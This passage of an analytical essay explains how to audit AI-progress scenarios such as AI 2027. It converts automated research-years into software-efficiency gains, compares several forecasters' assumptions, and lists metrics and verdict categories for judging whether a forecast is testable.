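An auditor can use this assumption to attempt the missing conversion:

1. Cumulative research stands at 15 years, at the 2025 pace, when the superhuman AI researcher arrives. The superhuman coder comes 4 human-only years earlier, at about 11.
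2. Adding the 19 and 95 years brings the total to about 129 at superintelligence.
3. Research has then grown by a factor of 129/11, or 11.7, which is about 3.6 doublings.
4. Multiply the doublings by r to get the software gain.

| Assumption | Software gain | OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.2 (Davidson's later estimate) | 19× | 1.3 |
| r = 2 (Davidson's best guess in 2022) | 140× | 2.1 |
| r = 4 (Kokotajlo and Lifland) | 19,000× | 4.3 |
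| A constant 3× a year | 10^56× | 56 |

With Kokotajlo and Lifland's own r, the 118 years amount to only 4.3 OOMs, slightly above GATE's limit and well below the others. The result also looks reasonable at the start, when one more year of human-only research after the superhuman coder would improve software about 1.4×, close to the measured rates at constant compute. By the end, another such year would add only about 3%, so the multiplier of 2,000 applies to a very slow rate of progress.

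In the story, those 4.3 OOMs take nine months, a pace of 5.7 OOMs a year. The forecast assumes no growth in training compute, so the right comparison is 1.6× a year, which makes the acceleration about 28-fold. Compared with 3× a year, it would be 12-fold, and with 10×, about 6-fold. All three exceed Cotra's estimate for Anthropic.

The conversion is rough because it treats a doubling in the value of an AI researcher as a doubling in software efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland compare their r directly with Davidson's, which rests mainly on efficiency, but they think new capabilities can be worth far more than any efficiency gain. They also expect r to fall near the limits of intelligence, which would make 4.3 OOMs an overestimate. They could therefore reject this figure without contradicting themselves.

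An auditor needs *AI 2027* to give its own figure for how many OOMs the 118 years represent. Without one, they could mean anything from about 1 OOM to 56, and no comparison with past rates or ceilings can settle whether the forecast is plausible. *AI 2027* does make clear that some of its other numbers don't matter. It has the progress multiplier reaching 1 million by 2035, but says the story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000.

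### A forecast with a stated rate

Other forecasters have made the comparison much easier. Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (METR, February 2026) reduces the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model to 8. One of the 8 is the rate of software progress at the start of 2026, which Kwa sets at 5× a year. In most simulations, software becomes between 1,000 and 10 million times as efficient by 2035.

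Spread over nine years, this is 0.33 to 0.78 OOMs, or 2.2× to 6×, a year. The forecast therefore requires no acceleration beyond past rates, even though it leads to nearly complete automation of AI research. Automation still matters in the model because AI labour offsets the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

A forecast that states its rate can still be wrong. Kwa would have liked to test the model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is infeasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. The date of 99% automation depends most on how quickly improvements get harder and how much automation each gain in capability brings. Kwa suggests ways to measure the second, such as repeating productivity trials over time or giving old models the tasks that people now give to new ones.

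### The case against using past rates

Scenario writers can object that these past rates all describe human researchers, and that there is no reason to expect the same pace if AI takes over the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI. It says that a system able to design its own successor doesn't exist yet and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

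Kokotajlo and Lifland add that human ability shows no sign of an upper limit. The best researchers are several times as good as typical ones at choosing experiments, and the pair guess that the best researcher from a thousand Earths would be about 10 times as good as today's best. They call this reasoning highly speculative.

Their best evidence is the record of earlier forecasts. Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report estimated the compute needed for human-level AI, based partly on the brain, and gave a central date in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but assumed that software would improve only about 30% a year. Later estimates put the improvement at 200% a year, a tripling each year. Over ten years, software would improve 59,000-fold at that rate, compared with 14-fold at Cotra's. When John Crox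 put newer figures for compute and software into Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's, the predicted date moved to 2030.

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's rate for AlexNet, about 1.7× a year, but lowered it, reasoning that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not for an AI that transforms the economy. Astral Codex Ten argues that AlexNet was also a poor guide because it was an easy target by then and most of the simple gains had already been made.

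This was an obvious weak point. Cotra reported spending less time on software than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later criticised the model for using single values for software and chip prices instead of distributions. Using a range of 1.3× to 3× would have shown how much the date depended on one poorly researched number.

Much of the 3× came while training compute was growing. At constant compute, the measured rate is about 1.6×, very close to Hernandez and Brown's. Cotra's forecast assumed growing compute, so 1.3× was the wrong figure for it, but that mistake is not a reason to expect 3× in a scenario with fixed hardware.

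In OOMs a year, 3× is about four times as fast as 1.3×. An error of that size would account for the 3.5-fold acceleration that the one-year scenario needs at a past rate of 10×, but not for the 12- to 28-fold acceleration in the conversion of *AI 2027*.

Forecasters have since erred in both directions. AI Futures Project concedes that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was helping researchers in early 2025, because METR had not yet published its finding that AI slowed developers down. Besides the error over diminishing returns, the group had left experiment compute out of its timelines model. Adding it made the median arrival date for a superhuman coder about a year later.

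Progress was then faster than the more cautious forecasts had predicted. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (5 March 2026), Ajeya Cotra called her own 14 January forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. These forecasts were of capability, not software efficiency, but the revisions are a good reason to keep the upper end of the range open.

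### Stating a break in numbers

Past rates of software progress do not limit automated research, so an auditor should use them as a baseline for measuring the size of the break from trend that a writer predicts. The writer can still say when the break will happen, how large it will be, and what people should see beforehand.

Researchers already describe past breaks this way. Epoch AI found that growth in the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. A writer could predict a break in the same form, such as a fivefold acceleration in software progress from March 2027.

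An auditor might check the one-year scenario against the ECI, which rose by about 5 points for each OOM of effective compute before reasoning models. If that still holds, 4 OOMs would raise the ECI by about 20 points in the year, compared with 14 a year recently. The difference is 6 points, and Epoch's interval for a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, spans about 7 points (151.5 to 158.4), so an auditor would probably need most of a year's releases to tell the two rates apart. A prediction of 12-fold acceleration would be much easier to check.

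Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate AI's effect on coding speed, if someone ran a good study of it every six months. He is also watching revenue, according to the AI Futures Project post that introduced the group's new model. Revenue growth of 4× or more in 2026 would suggest that powerful AI will arrive earlier, and growth of 2× or less would suggest that it will arrive later. Outsiders can check revenue, but it is weak evidence of whether progress comes from software or chips.

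### What writers and laboratories could publish

A scenario writer could make a software claim checkable with a few additional numbers:

- effective compute at the start and end of each stage, with training compute listed separately
- the rate at which software would improve without AI's help, and how that rate falls as ideas run out
- the assumed ceiling, and how far software is from it when the story begins
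- the length of each training run and the number of model generations
- a date by which a particular measurement would show that the story is wrong

Laboratories have better information than any writer. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, proposed 14 metrics that companies, governments or outside researchers could track. Several would help directly with an audit:

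| Metric | Use in an audit | How practical it is |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance | Replaces the choice between 1.6×, 3× and 10× | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute between research activities | Shows what is available for experiments, retraining and AI researchers | Relatively straightforward |
| Number and seniority of researchers | Gives the human part of research labour | Relatively straightforward |
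| Compute as a share of research spending | Helps to weight compute against labour | Relatively straightforward |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Measures how much AI adds | Moderate, because skilled participants are expensive |

Chan and colleagues want the first metric to cover both training and inference. A company should also report it separately for a constant training budget and for a growing one, since some improvements save more compute in larger runs.

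Not all of this has to be public. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments confidentially collect data on how companies divide their compute and what share of their spending goes to it, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Those totals would be enough to choose a past rate, but not to audit a scenario in which one company pulls ahead of the rest.

The companies already publish some figures on automation, but these are hard to use. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. "Leads" means Claude does most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. OpenAI said its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August (Fortune, 2026).

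Neither figure measures acceleration. If Claude had fully automated 26% of the work and the rest were the bottleneck, Kwa's formula, 1/(1 − f), would give a speed-up of 1.35×. If an agent-workday were worth a human one, OpenAI would have 4.1 times its human labour. Both readings go beyond what the companies reported. Bodkin and colleagues also point out that neither company has said at what level of these metrics it would limit its use of AI in research.

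Even a good measurement of researchers' productivity has to be converted into an estimate of software progress, and people disagree about how to do that. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it observed. Staff reported a gain of 4×, so the required gain would be about 40×. Greenblatt thinks that making researchers 5 times as fast would be enough. A company that publishes a productivity figure should therefore also publish the calculation that links it to software progress.

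Some gaps need new experiments. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests running trials with different compute budgets, removing individual improvements from models at larger scales, and measuring progress in post-training. He suspects that some people inside AI companies already know part of the answer.

### Three possible verdicts

A scenario that stays within past rates and passes the physical checks needs no further explanation from its writer. Other scenarios fall into one of these groups:

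| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted | The story conflicts with a known physical quantity or with its own numbers | Software improves 2,900-fold in a year through a series of new models that each take nine months to train |
| Needs acceleration | The numbers are consistent, but software must improve faster than it has before | Aschenbrenner's five OOMs in a year, which is 5 times the past pace at 10× a year, 10 times at 3× and 25 times at 1.6× |
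| Untestable as written | The story gives no software gain, or no way to calculate one | *AI 2027* between March and December 2027 |

An auditor who reaches the middle verdict should always give both the acceleration factor and the past rate used to calculate it. The same scenario can need 5-fold or 25-fold acceleration depending on the past rate assumed, and readers may disagree about that rate without disagreeing about the scenario.

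Exceeding a proposed ceiling is not enough to contradict a scenario, because the proposals range from 4 to 16 OOMs and are mostly guesswork. "Untestable" means that a specific number is missing, not that the story is unlikely. A rough estimate of that number, even with a wide range, would be enough to move the scenario into one of the other groups.
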